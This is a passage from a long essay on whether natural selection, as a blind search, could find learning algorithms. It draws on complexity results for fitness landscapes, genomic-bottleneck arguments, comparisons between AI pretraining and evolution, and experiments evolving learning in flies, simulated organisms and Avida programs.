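The most useful finding is that neutral mutations can apparently help a population reach later improvements. When Fidalgo and Ye accepted only beneficial mutations, evolving the majority function succeeded in 60 percent of runs with 10 variables and in none with 20 or more. Their standard setting, which also accepted neutral mutations, had done well up to 30 variables.

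### When the search takes exponential time

Valiant's cell always has a score that selection can act on. Chatterjee and colleagues consider a population that lacks some function altogether and has to find a DNA sequence that provides it. In their basic model, every sequence within a certain distance of an ideal one works and all others are equally useless, so the population wanders at random until it reaches a sequence that works.

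Whether a population reaches a working DNA sequence in reasonable time depends on a sharp threshold in how far the working region extends from the ideal sequence. A random sequence differs from the ideal at about three quarters of its positions. If the working region extends further than that, random drift carries the population into it in polynomial time, but if the region is any narrower, the expected time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. An average bacterial gene has about 1,000 letters. Even under the extremely generous assumption that matching the ideal at least at half of them is enough, only about one random sequence in 10^64 would work.

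Running many searches in parallel does not help if they all start far from the target, and starting near it is not enough for a single search to succeed. If only two letters out of 1,000 are wrong, the next mutation will hit a correct letter 499 times out of 500, so the population will usually drift away from the target. Chatterjee and colleagues add that recombination shortens the search by at most a factor proportional to the sequence's length, which is not enough to make an exponential search time polynomial.

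A steady supply of new starting points close to the target does help. Gene duplication can provide one, because the original gene keeps working while spare copies continue to arise. Suppose a copy is 1,000 letters long and two specific mutations away from a new function. It has 3,000 possible single-letter changes, so the chance that the first mutation is one of the two needed is 2 in 3,000, and the chance that the next is the other one is 1 in 3,000. About one copy in 4.5 million therefore acquires the new function in its first two mutations, even without selection, and a large population can produce millions of copies. If the copy were ten mutations away, it would take about 10^28 attempts.

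Valiant reached a similar view by another route. He proposes that evolution works by "evolvable target pursuit", a series of stages that each have a target within easy reach. Simple conjunctions and disjunctions evolve first, and their outputs become inputs to the next layer. Circuits of any complexity can develop this way as long as each layer is useful on its own. On both accounts, the number of parts in a brain matters less than whether each new ability was a small step from something earlier animals had.

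### Climbing without arriving

Selection can fail to reach a peak even when the path is uphill all the way. In Kauffman's NK model with maximal interaction, a population soon gets stuck on a minor peak. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) shows that with much weaker interaction, where the contribution of each site depends on only two others, there are landscapes and starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long. The population keeps improving but does not reach even a minor peak in any realistic time. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no evolutionary process could find a peak quickly on all such landscapes.

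His 2019 paper in *Genetics* extended the result to landscapes that look easy. These have a single peak, and no two mutations can each turn the other from helpful to harmful. From any starting point, there is an uphill path to the peak with at most one step per site, but a population that always adopts the fittest available mutant can miss that path. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) works through his construction, in which the climb takes 2^(*n*+1) − 2 steps for 2*n* sites. With 100 sites, that is about 2 × 10^15 steps, compared with at most 100 by the shortest path.

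Later work has looked for the boundary between easy and hard landscapes. If each site has a best letter regardless of the others, every climb is short. If each site has two possible letters, and sites interact only in pairs that form a network without loops, no climb takes more than *n*(*n* + 1)/2 steps, or 5,050 for 100 sites. But *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) reports exponentially long climbs on networks only slightly more complex than a chain.

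How quickly a population reaches a fitness peak also depends on how it chooses among improvements. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024) identifies a broad class of landscapes on which taking random uphill steps reaches the peak quickly, while always choosing the steepest step can take exponentially long. A hardness result for one kind of selection therefore need not apply to another.

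For the evolution of learning, failing to reach a peak may not matter, because an animal can learn well with a learning rule that still has room for improvement. The theorems limit how soon selection can reach a peak, but we can infer little from them about how good a learning rule it can find before then. Kaznatcheev sees the difficulty of reaching a peak as an explanation for open-ended evolution. According to the University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, his view is that computational complexity limits evolution and thereby allows it to continue indefinitely.

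### What evolution's success implies about the landscape

Evolution produced animals that learn, but this does not by itself show that the landscape of learning algorithms is easy to search, and therefore that a computer could search it too.

The hardness theorems don't refute this, because they are worst-case results. They show that selection fails on some parity functions and on some landscapes with a certain pattern of interaction. Nobody knows whether the landscapes that early nervous systems faced resembled these. Valiant concedes that parity may look biologically unnatural, but replies that his theory predicts this, since evolution cannot build on abilities it cannot reach.

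But the same reply weakens the inference from evolution's success. Evolution was not directed at finding learning algorithms, and biologists can study only the ones it found. If some powerful learning algorithms lie on isolated spikes in the fitness landscape, evolution would have missed them and left no trace of the failure. Its success supports only the narrower claim that at least some learning algorithms lie in a region that selection could reach from where it started. Those might be the best algorithms or just the easiest to reach.

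A single success does not show that anything is evolvable in Valiant's sense. His definition requires selection to succeed with high probability, from every starting point and for every target in a class. Life on Earth is one history from one starting point, and its success may have been partly luck, which is hard for us to detect because we would not be here to observe a failure.

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that blind search has no advantage when averaged over all possible landscapes, so if the region was easy, the real landscapes must have had helpful structure. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues proposed one source of that structure in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022). Mutations act on genomes, but selection acts on the organisms that develop from them. Many different genomes can produce the same form, and simple forms tend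 to have far more such genomes than complex ones.

Random mutation finds simple forms more often because they need fewer instructions. Suppose one form requires 10 specific letters of DNA and another requires 20, and the remaining letters make no difference. Then about a million (4^10) times as many genomes produce the first form as the second. Johnston and colleagues use algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that can produce it, to argue that the maximum probability of a form falls exponentially as its complexity increases. They found the predicted bias toward simple forms in protein complexes, the folded shapes of RNA and a model of a gene network.

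Mutation's bias toward simple forms could make blind search considerably more effective than the size of the genome suggests. If a short rule for strengthening useful connections counts as a simple form, mutation may produce such rules far more often than elaborate wiring diagrams. The argument is speculative when applied to brains, because the evidence comes from molecules and one small network. It also gives only an upper limit on how often a form appears, so some simple forms may be rare too, and a form that appears often is not necessarily useful. The same bias would make it harder for blind search to find any kind of intelligence that needs a long, specific set of instructions.

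## What evolution found: learning rules, inborn wiring and culture

Natural selection could have given animals learning algorithms, ready-made behaviour, or some of each. Only the learning algorithms bear directly on the argument about blind search. If a spider hunts by a fixed program in its genome, evolution found that program, but the spider's hunting is no evidence that evolution can find a good way to learn. One way to narrow the possibilities is to compare how much information a genome can hold with how much it would take to describe a brain.

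### Too little room for a wiring diagram

The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, so it can hold about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. *Lost in translation* compares this to the contents of an old compact disc.

The human brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with more than 1,000 synapses (connections to other neurons), so it has at least 10^14 synapses. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) calculates that listing every synapse's target would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, because identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits.

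The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons, and its wiring is largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that the worm's genome could easily hold a complete table of which neurons connect to which.

| Brain and method of listing | Genome (bits) | List (bits) | Size of the genome |
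|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, yes or no for every pair of neurons | 2 × 10^8 | 9 × 10^4 | about 2,000 times larger than needed |
| Human, one bit per synapse | 6 × 10^9 | 10^14 | about 17,000 times too small |
| Human, naming each synapse's target | 6 × 10^9 | 3.7 × 10^15 | about 600,000 times too small |
| The same, using only the 7 percent of the genome that selection preserves | 4 × 10^8 | 3.7 × 10^15 | about 9 million times too small |

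The calculation only rules out a human brain in which the genome fixes each connection separately. The genome has to contain rules instead, which could be for growing connections, adjusting them in response to experience, or both. The growth rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", for example, takes a few bits and wires a grid of any size, so the missing information doesn't have to come from experience.

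### The case for inborn behaviour

Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. He argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring rules in the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms.

Some of his best evidence comes from deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows of very different length and complexity. Pups raised by foster mothers of another species still built burrows like those of their biological parents. This rules out imitation, although a mouse could inherit a preference for a certain kind of burrow and learn by practice how to dig one. Other animals have almost no time to practise. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt from the start. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the example of newly hatched turtles, which head straight for the sea.

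Inborn skill has a selective advantage. Zador imagines one species that performs at 98 percent of its adult level from birth and another that starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up. If they are otherwise equal, the first species outcompetes the second, because more of its young survive that month and its generations are shorter. Learning is useful when the environment changes too quickly for genes to adapt. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

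Evolution may favour learning only under quite narrow conditions. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel credited the writer Gwern with the point that a skill has to matter enough to be worth learning, but not be so predictable that selection would do better to encode the finished circuit in the genome. Karpathy, an AI researcher, agreed that rapidly changing environments would be needed.

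Much behaviour is partly inborn and partly learned. Rats have neurons called place cells, each of which becomes active when the animal is in a particular spot, and together these cells form a map. Pups form such a map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is inborn. But which cell stands for which spot depends on where the rat has been, and the rat makes a new map in each new environment.

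### Experiments with artificial genomes

If Zador is right, a small genome must be able to specify a large network that works without training. Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested this with artificial neural networks. A large network, representing the brain, performed a task. A much smaller network, representing the genome, took the binary labels of any two neurons in the large network and calculated the strength of the connection between them.

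The large network trained on its task for a while, and the small network then adjusted until it could roughly reproduce the resulting connection strengths. The large network started its next round from that imperfect copy. The group ran 500 rounds in the experiment on handwritten digits. Random guessing would score 10 percent on each of the image tasks below.

| Task | Compression | Score before any training | Score of a fully trained network |
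|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94 percent | 98 percent |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79 percent | 98 percent |
| Small photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76 percent | 89 percent |

When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated connections in the digit network, its initial score fell to chance, so the small network had captured specific wiring and not just a typical range of connection strengths. In the video game BeamRider, initial performance was still nearly perfect after compression of about 3,500-fold. A simulated cheetah that had to learn to run also began well, but with only 4.9-fold compression.

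The compressed genomes mostly stored ability at the task, not a better way to learn. The photograph network had a head start but improved at the same rate as one that started from random connections. The digit network was slower than a random one at learning to recognize clothing, apparently because it first had to unlearn the digits. Compression helped with some transfers, though. For example, when the researchers made gravity 50 percent stronger, the compressed cheetah adapted much faster than an uncompressed one, which had learned odd tricks such as sliding on its back.

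These experiments show that small genomes can encode capable networks, but not that a blind search could find those genomes. Both levels of training used gradients, and the genome network learned directly from what the large network had learned. This is Lamarckian inheritance, in which parents pass on what they have learned, and animals do not evolve this way. The compression is also far short of the 600,000-fold that a human brain would need. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the method to recurrent networks, whose internal loops let them retain information over time. The compressed networks did as well as directly trained ones on a parity task and a memory task, but the search again used gradients, and the paper leaves evolutionary search to future work.

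Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, removed Lamarckian inheritance. Their outer search added random noise to a network's starting connections. Each network then learned by gradient descent, and selection favoured those that performed best afterwards. Offspring inherited their parents' connections from before learning, so nothing a parent had learned passed directly to them.

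With evolution alone, these networks lasted about five time steps on a pole-balancing task, no better than untrained networks, while successful networks lasted 1,000. But in a second task, in which networks learned the attributes of various items, 4,000 generations of selection cut the training they needed from 1,597 passes through the data to 148. Selecting for performance after learning produced fast learners with no useful inborn behaviour, roughly the opposite of what Shuvaev and colleagues found.

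This is better evidence for blind search because the mutations were random, but it is still limited. The journal assessed the evidence as incomplete. The figure of 148 did not vary between runs, which suggests that all the runs began from a single evolved network. Every generation also faced the same task. The researchers supplied the learning rule, so selection only found a good starting point for that rule.

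Nobody has settled whether a small genome is an advantage. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so the human genome could have been much larger. He suggests that the genome's limited size is useful because it favours general wiring rules over specific details. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, predicts that organisms with larger and more complex systems of gene regulation will find more general solutions. He presents no new data but reasons from machine learning, where networks with far more adjustable parameters than they need to fit their data often perform better on new cases than smaller networks do. The two ideas may be compatible, because a genome can be tiny compared with the brain it builds and still have many more adjustable parts than it needs for any one behaviour.

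### The case for learning from scratch

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives learning a much larger role in the human brain. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, revised in January 2026, he proposes that more than 90 percent of the brain learns from scratch. That share includes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, but not the brainstem.

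*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk by the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, describes Byrnes's theory of the brain as two interacting systems. A learning subsystem starts out somewhat like an artificial neural network with random connections. A mostly hardwired steering subsystem sets the goals, priorities and rewards that shape what the learning subsystem learns. In an interview with Patel in December 2025, Marblestone argued that the brain's abilities depend more on these reward functions than on its architecture.

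The genome could easily hold the information this theory requires, since one learning rule can operate throughout the cortex and the list of rewards may be fairly short. The theory also offers another explanation for the burrows of deer mice, which might inherit rewards for digging a particular kind. Zador notes that the wiring of the visual cortex is quite similar to that of the auditory cortex. A general learning algorithm would explain this similarity, but repeating the same wiring would also be a good way for a small genome to build a large brain, whatever the cortex did.

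Byrnes and Zador disagree less than they seem to. Byrnes hypothesizes that 90 percent of the human brain learns from scratch, while Zador's claim is about behaviours across the animal kingdom, including those of insects that live for a few weeks. A tenth of a brain could control most of what a newborn animal does. Zador also calls humans an outlier, since we may spend more time learning than any other animal.

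The remaining disagreement affects what evolution shows about blind search. If Byrnes is right, selection found a learning algorithm general enough to handle vision, language and planning. Zador thinks selection pushes animals to learn only what they need to survive, in which case it may have found many narrow learning mechanisms that each depend on a good deal of inborn wiring.

### Does training an AI resemble evolution?

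Much of this debate is now about large language models. Developers pretrain a model by using gradient descent to adjust billions of connection strengths until the model is good at predicting text. The pretrained model can then pick up patterns from its input without any change to its connections, which is called in-context learning. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares pretraining to human evolution and in-context learning to human learning.

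Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), likewise argue that models evolve language rather than learn it. A person would need 2,855 years to read the training text of the 2020 model GPT-3, according to an estimate they got from ChatGPT, so the scale of training is closer to a species' evolution than to a child's learning. They compare each step of gradient descent to a small mutation. But gradient descent calculates the direction of each step, so pretraining is not a blind search, even if its scale and results resemble evolution's.

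Karpathy has called pretraining "crappy evolution", meaning a practical way to give a model a useful starting point, roughly as evolution gives a zebra the wiring to run within minutes of birth. Patel objected that the genome has no room for a brain's connection strengths, so evolution must mostly provide an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, while pretraining provides the knowledge. Karpathy replied that during pretraining a model absorbs facts but also develops internal circuits for learning in context. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the circuits.

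In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, placed pretraining somewhere between evolution and human learning. Models need trillions of words, far more than any person hears, but they start with random connections, while a human brain starts with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. On this account, some of the extra data makes up for the evolution that models never had. Patel asked why companies were still building special training environments to teach models individual office programs if models learn so efficiently in context after pretraining. Amodei answered that the purpose was to produce general ability, not to cover each skill.

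In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes rejects the comparison between pretraining and evolution. He compares the genome to the code for a learning program, a lifetime of learning to running that program, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained model. Engineers write the code, so in his analogy they take evolution's place.

He also gives a reason to expect that they will keep doing so. Automated search works best for things that take little computing to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as a program that recognizes trucks. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few simple principles, and testing one can take weeks on a supercomputer. Short, simple rules are easier for a blind search to find by chance, but the search has to run a whole course of learning to test each one.

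Byrnes supported his prediction by observing that people had directly invented every well-known learning algorithm. Oh and colleagues found a learning rule through a search, which weakens that evidence, although the search used gradients and people designed the network that represented the rule.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to the comparison for another reason. In his view, evolution is an outer search over learning processes, and it uses its resources in a way that no sensible AI developer would copy. Each animal starts learning from scratch, goes through perhaps a billion learning steps, and then dies. The outer search then changes the genome slightly, and almost everything the animal learned is lost. AI developers instead put most of their computation into training one large model and relatively little into searching for better ways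 to train it.

### How much culture adds

Humans avoid some of this waste because they pass on part of what they learn. Pope roughly estimates the effect by assuming that a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years. One person then makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes a single step. Pope concludes that even if only 1/10,000 of what people learn enters their culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

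He assumed his inputs rather than measuring them. He also assumed that one update in a brain adds at least as much as one generation of selection, and nobody knows whether that is true. The ratio could easily be a thousand times too high, but even then culture would be about 100 times faster.

The historical record also suggests that culture accounts for much of what people can now do. In his conversation with Karpathy, Patel cites Pope's point that people seem to have had modern cognitive abilities about 60,000 years ago, yet agriculture began only about 10,000 years ago. At one bit per generation, selection could have added only about 60 bytes to the genome in the roughly 500 generations since then. Looser limits would allow more, but genetic change is still unlikely to explain writing, mathematics and science. Zador adds that there is no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamentally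 new principle that a mouse's brain lacks.

Culture may have been slow to start because it is of little use to the first individual capable of it. Byrnes describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which early humans had no reason to share ideas if nobody was listening, and no reason to listen if nobody was sharing. Once this changed, each generation could build on the last. As van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro point out, nobody could derive modern physics or make a computer alone.

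Culture's share of human intelligence can't be given as an exact percentage, because genes and culture depend on each other. A chimpanzee raised among books will not learn to read, and a person raised without language or teaching will not invent algebra. Culture does affect how much credit blind search deserves, because cultural change is at least partly a search with foresight. People often try ideas that they have some reason to expect will work, and they can reject a bad plan in their imagination before acting on it. Blind search produced brains that could learn from other people, and people with those brains then produced physics and computer programming.

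Shulman and Bostrom's first premise, that evolution produced human intelligence, therefore needs a qualification. Culture created many of the domains in which human-level AI would have to match people. This makes the task of blind search easier in one respect, since it only has to find a capable learner, not a physicist. But a computer that reran evolution as far as the first modern humans would still have to simulate a society of them for thousands of years, or give them access to our culture. Language models have that access from the start because they train on what people have written. Their abilities are evidence of what gradient descent can do with the products of human culture, but little evidence of how far a blind search could get without those products.

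## Experiments in which selection produced learning

Life on Earth is a single run of evolution, and nobody can count the planets where a similar run failed. Researchers can repeat an experiment many times and count the failures, so they are less likely to mistake a lucky success for a typical one. Some have bred animals that learn faster than their ancestors. Others have started with computer programs that couldn't learn and evolved ones that could. How strongly each result supports the claim that blind search can find learning algorithms depends on what the researchers supplied in advance.

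### When learning pays

Learning is usually an advantage where the world changes too quickly for genes to adapt, provided the best action stays the same long enough within a lifetime for experience to help.

Suppose an animal chooses between two actions, and the same one is best in a share *f* of generations. An animal born with a preference for that action is right with probability *f*. An animal that learns is right with probability *r*, which depends on how well its experience predicts the best action. If learning has a cost *c* in the same units, it pays when

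*r* − *c* > *f*.

With *f* = 0.5, *r* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1, the learner does much better than the inborn preference. With *f* = 0.95, the inborn preference does better even if *c* = 0. If the best action keeps changing within a single life, past experience predicts it poorly, so *r* falls towards 0.5 and learning is useless again.

Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, studied how change affects learning and inborn preference. In later work that *Origins of Knowledge* summarizes, they paired a bad taste with either a colour or an odour for dozens of generations of fruit flies. The results supported their hypothesis that reliable associations in a population's past shape what its members can learn.

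Selection can therefore favour learning about one kind of cue without favouring learning in general. For example, rats easily associate stomach illness with a taste but not with a light or a sound. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* explains this as selection adjusting a learning mechanism to the animal's circumstances, since food is more likely than light to cause illness.

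### Breeding better learners

*Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) describes a fruit-fly experiment that Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki first published in 2002. They began with the descendants of 2,000 flies caught in Basel and kept eight selected and eight control populations for 51 generations.

In each generation, 150 flies from each population could lay eggs on an orange jelly or a pineapple jelly during three periods of three hours. In the first period, one of the jellies given to the selected populations contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. Neither jelly contained quinine after that. The researchers bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the third period on the jelly that had never been bitter, so a fly that remembered which jelly to avoid tended to leave more offspring. They switched the bitter fruit every generation,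 so an inborn preference for orange or pineapple did not help in the long run. The control flies never encountered quinine.

At the start, the quinine had no detectable effect on where flies laid their eggs later. From about generation 15, the selected flies consistently avoided the jelly that had been bitter. Mery estimates that by generation 23, better learning would have given them a 15 percent reproductive advantage over the control flies under these conditions. Later tests with a different training method showed what had changed:

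| Test | Selected flies | Control flies |
|---|---|---|
| Training needed for a clear effect | 45 minutes | 135 to 225 minutes |
| Strength of the effect after 315 minutes of training | about the same | about the same |
| How long the effect of 225 minutes of training was detectable | at least 3 hours | less than 2 hours |

The selected flies also learned to avoid apple or tomato jelly, so they had not merely evolved a special response to orange and pineapple.

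The control flies could already learn, and with enough training they learned as well as the selected flies. Selection improved this existing ability by making learning faster and memory longer-lasting. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 generations, which at 150 flies each included only 3,000 flies. That left little opportunity for useful new mutations, so selection probably worked mostly by combining gene variants that wild flies already carried. Mery attributes the later slowdown to a loss of genetic variation.

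Direct selection can work even faster. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* describes an experiment that trained female parasitic wasps by letting them lay eggs in hosts on a yellow or blue background. A day later, the researchers let each wasp choose between the colours and bred only from those that chose the colour they had been trained on. Learning improved in all four selected lines within ten generations. These wasps, too, could already learn before the experiment began.

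Better learning had drawbacks for the flies. Larvae from the selected populations competed less well for food, a disadvantage they had whether or not they learned anything as adults. In another experiment, flies that had to learn something every day laid fewer eggs.

Selection can improve learning even without an unpredictable environment. In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) always rewarded the same choice, and learning still improved, although the costs above suggest that it should not evolve where the best choice never changes. This doesn't necessarily contradict the inequality above, because a fly whose inborn preference is still weak often makes the wrong choice even in a constant world, and learning can correct it.

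### How learning turns a spike into a slope

Learning can also change what selection can find. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated this with a deliberately extreme case. The simulated organism had a brain with 20 possible connections, each either present or absent. Only one of the 2^20 combinations (about a million) gave any benefit. An organism with 19 correct connections did no better than one with none, so the fitness landscape was flat except for a single spike.

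Each connection had its own gene, which came in three forms. A 1 meant that the connection was present, a 0 meant that it was absent, and a question mark left it to be set by learning. During its life, an organism repeatedly tried random settings for its question marks and stopped if it found the correct combination. Its offspring inherited the question marks, not the settings it had found.

If all of an organism's fixed genes are correct, its chance of success depends on how many question marks it has. Suppose that it gets 1,000 trials:

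| Question marks | Chance of success in one trial | Chance of success in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.1 percent |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 3 percent |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 22 percent |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 62 percent |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 98 percent |

With learning, each question mark that mutation replaces with the correct setting improves the odds of success, so selection can favor each step toward the fully correct genome. One wrong fixed gene still makes success impossible, but genomes without one are fairly common. If half the genes start as question marks and the rest are random, about one organism in 315 has no wrong genes, compared with one in a million that would be completely correct without learning.

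In the simulation, the learning population solved the problem after producing far fewer than 2^20 organisms, while the population without learning never solved it. Hinton and Nowlan calculate that in a search this difficult, one learning trial can be almost as useful to evolution as producing and testing a new organism. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. According to *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), the mechanism gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

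The experiment suggests that once selection has found a crude form of learning, some further improvements in the brain may become much easier to find. It does not show that selection can produce learning, because Hinton and Nowlan supplied the ability to learn. They also supplied an ability to recognize the correct combination, and they acknowledge that this ability has to exist before the Baldwin effect can begin.

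It is uncertain how often this happens in nature. Hinton and Nowlan concede that the effect is of little interest if natural landscapes already have gentle slopes. Learning can also hide differences between genomes. An organism with three question marks finds the answer after eight trials on average, so selection for replacing the last few is weak. In the fly experiments, Mery found that learning sometimes accelerated the evolution of an inborn preference and sometimes slowed it. Learning should accelerate evolution when it widens the reproductive gap between flies with better and worse inborn preferences, and slow evolution when it narrows that gap.

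### Evolving a learning rule

In *The Evolution of Learning* (1990), David Chalmers tested part of the evolutionary argument for AI, which he stated twenty years later. He evolved rules for adjusting the connections of very small neural networks. Each network had two to seven inputs and one output, and began with random connections. After each example, the network received the correct answer and applied its rule to every connection.

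The rule could use four numbers: the connection's current strength *w*, the activity of its input *a*, the network's output *o* and the correct output *t*. A genome of 35 bits set the coefficients *k* in this formula for the change in *w*:

Δ*w* = *k*₀(*k*₁*w* + *k*₂*a* + *k*₃*o* + *k*₄*t* + *k*₅*wa* + *k*₆*wo* + *k*₇*wt* + *k*₈*ao* + *k*₉*at* + *k*₁₀*ot*).

Each run had a population of 40 rules and usually lasted 1,000 generations. A rule's fitness was its average accuracy on 20 tasks after ten passes through the examples. The initial rules scored between 40 and 60 percent, where 50 percent is chance. The best rules at the end of ten runs averaged 92.3 percent.

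In about a fifth of runs, the search found the delta rule, which engineers already knew as a powerful method for networks of this kind. The rule changes each connection in proportion to *a*(*t* − *o*), where *a* is the input's activity, *t* is the target output and *o* is the actual output. If the output is too low, it strengthens the connections from active inputs, and if the output is too high, it weakens them.

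General learning required a varied environment. When Chalmers used only one task during evolution, the winning rules averaged about 90 percent on that task but only 53 percent on new ones, because they had evolved to develop one fixed skill. With about ten tasks, the rules did almost as well on new tasks as on those used during evolution.

The mutations were random, so this was a blind search that found a real learning algorithm. But it searched a very narrow space. Chalmers admits that he chose a formula that could express the delta rule, and under his encoding about one genome in 1.5 million expresses it at some learning rate. A run tested at most 40,000 genomes, and drawing that many at random would find the delta rule in roughly one run in 37. Selection did about seven times better, a useful but modest improvement.

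Chalmers also recognized that evolving backpropagation this way would need either a very complex encoding or one designed specifically to allow it. Backpropagation is the standard method for calculating how to adjust the connections in a network with several layers. AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google built in 2020, largely overcame this difficulty. Its programs started empty, and random mutations added, removed and changed basic mathematical operations. Selection found programs that amounted to two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation. On small image-recognition tasks, it then found programs that outperformed those networks, using techniques that human researchers had also invented.

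This is stronger evidence for blind search, because nobody had reduced the problem to choosing ten coefficients. Unlike the 2025 search by Oh and colleagues, the outer search used no gradients, although the learning it discovered did use them. Still, the designers divided every program into three parts, for setup, prediction and learning, and ran the learning part on each training example with the correct answer available. Selection therefore had to produce a learning rule, but the programs already had a place for one. The designers also supplied memory and operations on whole matrices.

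### Learning from ancestors that could not learn

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020) tested selection on a harder problem, using Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. The first program in each population could only reproduce. Mutations could add instructions for moving, turning, sensing, storing numbers and comparing them, but no single instruction made a program learn.

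Each program had to follow a winding trail of food, and the food at each point carried a number as a cue for which way to go. The number for "straight on" was always 0, and empty ground always gave −1, so programs could evolve inborn responses to both. The numbers for "left" and "right" were chosen at random for each new life, so a program had to learn what at least one of them meant to follow the trail without repeated mistakes. The better a program did, the faster its offspring ran and reproduced.

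The researchers tested four kinds of trail, with 50 populations of up to 3,600 programs on each:

| Start of the trail | Populations that could finish the trail | Used learning | Used other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn always to the right | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| First turn left, second turn right | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Number of steps before the first turn signals its direction | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

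Seven percent of all the populations evolved learning, counting those that did not reach the end. Most of the other successful programs used what Pontes and colleagues call error recovery, which meant always trying the same direction first, then going back and trying the other if that step left the trail. These programs repeated the same mistake for their whole lives but still scored about 80 percent of the maximum. Programs that learned scored 97 to 99 percent. Pontes and colleagues suggest that learning was rare partly because error recovery was already so good, and not because the computation was especially difficult.

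The random trails met all the usual conditions for learning to be useful, but no program on them got past the first turn. Chance probably doesn't explain this, because if learning were as likely there as on the other trails, 50 failures in a row would happen less than 1 percent of the time. The predictable starts on the other trails let programs evolve simple reflexes first, and learning then used those reflexes. All 21 lineages the researchers traced evolved movement, then sensing, then reflexes for following the trail, and finally learning.

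In one lineage, a single mutation turned error recovery into learning and raised the score from 81 to 98 percent. The program could already store a cue in memory, but this ability had been useless. The mutation made it store the cue after a mistake. The change produced learning only because many earlier mutations had put the other parts in place.

The learning that evolved was also limited. Most of the learners on the first set of trails formed one association early in life and could never change it. Only two populations evolved learning that worked however the trail started. To get more flexible learning, Pontes and colleagues ran another 900 populations on trails where the meanings of "left" and "right" swapped near the end. Only 18 evolved any ability to relearn. Ten of those could cope with repeated swaps, even though their ancestors had never experienced more than one in a lifetime.

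Avida's designers supplied less than Chalmers did, but still a lot. The programs had working memory from the start, although reducing it from 26 numbers to two made no significant difference. Every sequence of instructions was a valid program, so no mutation could make one crash. The sensor gave the programs a clean number instead of an image or a smell. Most importantly, the researchers chose trails that began with an easy part. Natural environments may have contained similar stepping stones, but nobody put them there to help learning evolve.

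### Measuring the luck

Programs can be saved and restarted, so researchers can measure how much a result depended on chance. In *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, Ferguson and Ofria (2023) did this with a simplified version of the trail task. They ran 200 populations for about 3,600 generations each. Learning evolved and lasted in 16 of them, while 140 ended up with error correction.

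They then went back to earlier ancestors in four of the successful lineages and restarted evolution about 50 times from each. The chance of evolving learning was 8 percent from the original ancestor and above 90 percent from some later ancestors, even though those ancestors couldn't yet learn.

Much of the increase came from single mutations. The most important one in each lineage raised the chance of learning by 36 to 64 percentage points. These mutations did not stand out when they appeared. One was beneficial, two had no effect on fitness and one was harmful. Learning appeared 53 steps after the crucial mutation in one lineage and 91 steps after it in another.

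Observers on Earth can't do this with their own history. Learning evolved in only 16 of the 200 populations, but someone who studied only the later part of one successful lineage might conclude that it was almost inevitable. Still, a success rate of 8 percent is not a serious obstacle to blind search on a computer, because a programmer who runs the experiment 50 times has about a 98 percent chance of at least one success. Each run of 3,600 programs over 3,600 generations produces about 13 million programs, so each success takes about 160 million programs on average.

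### Bigger worlds without learning

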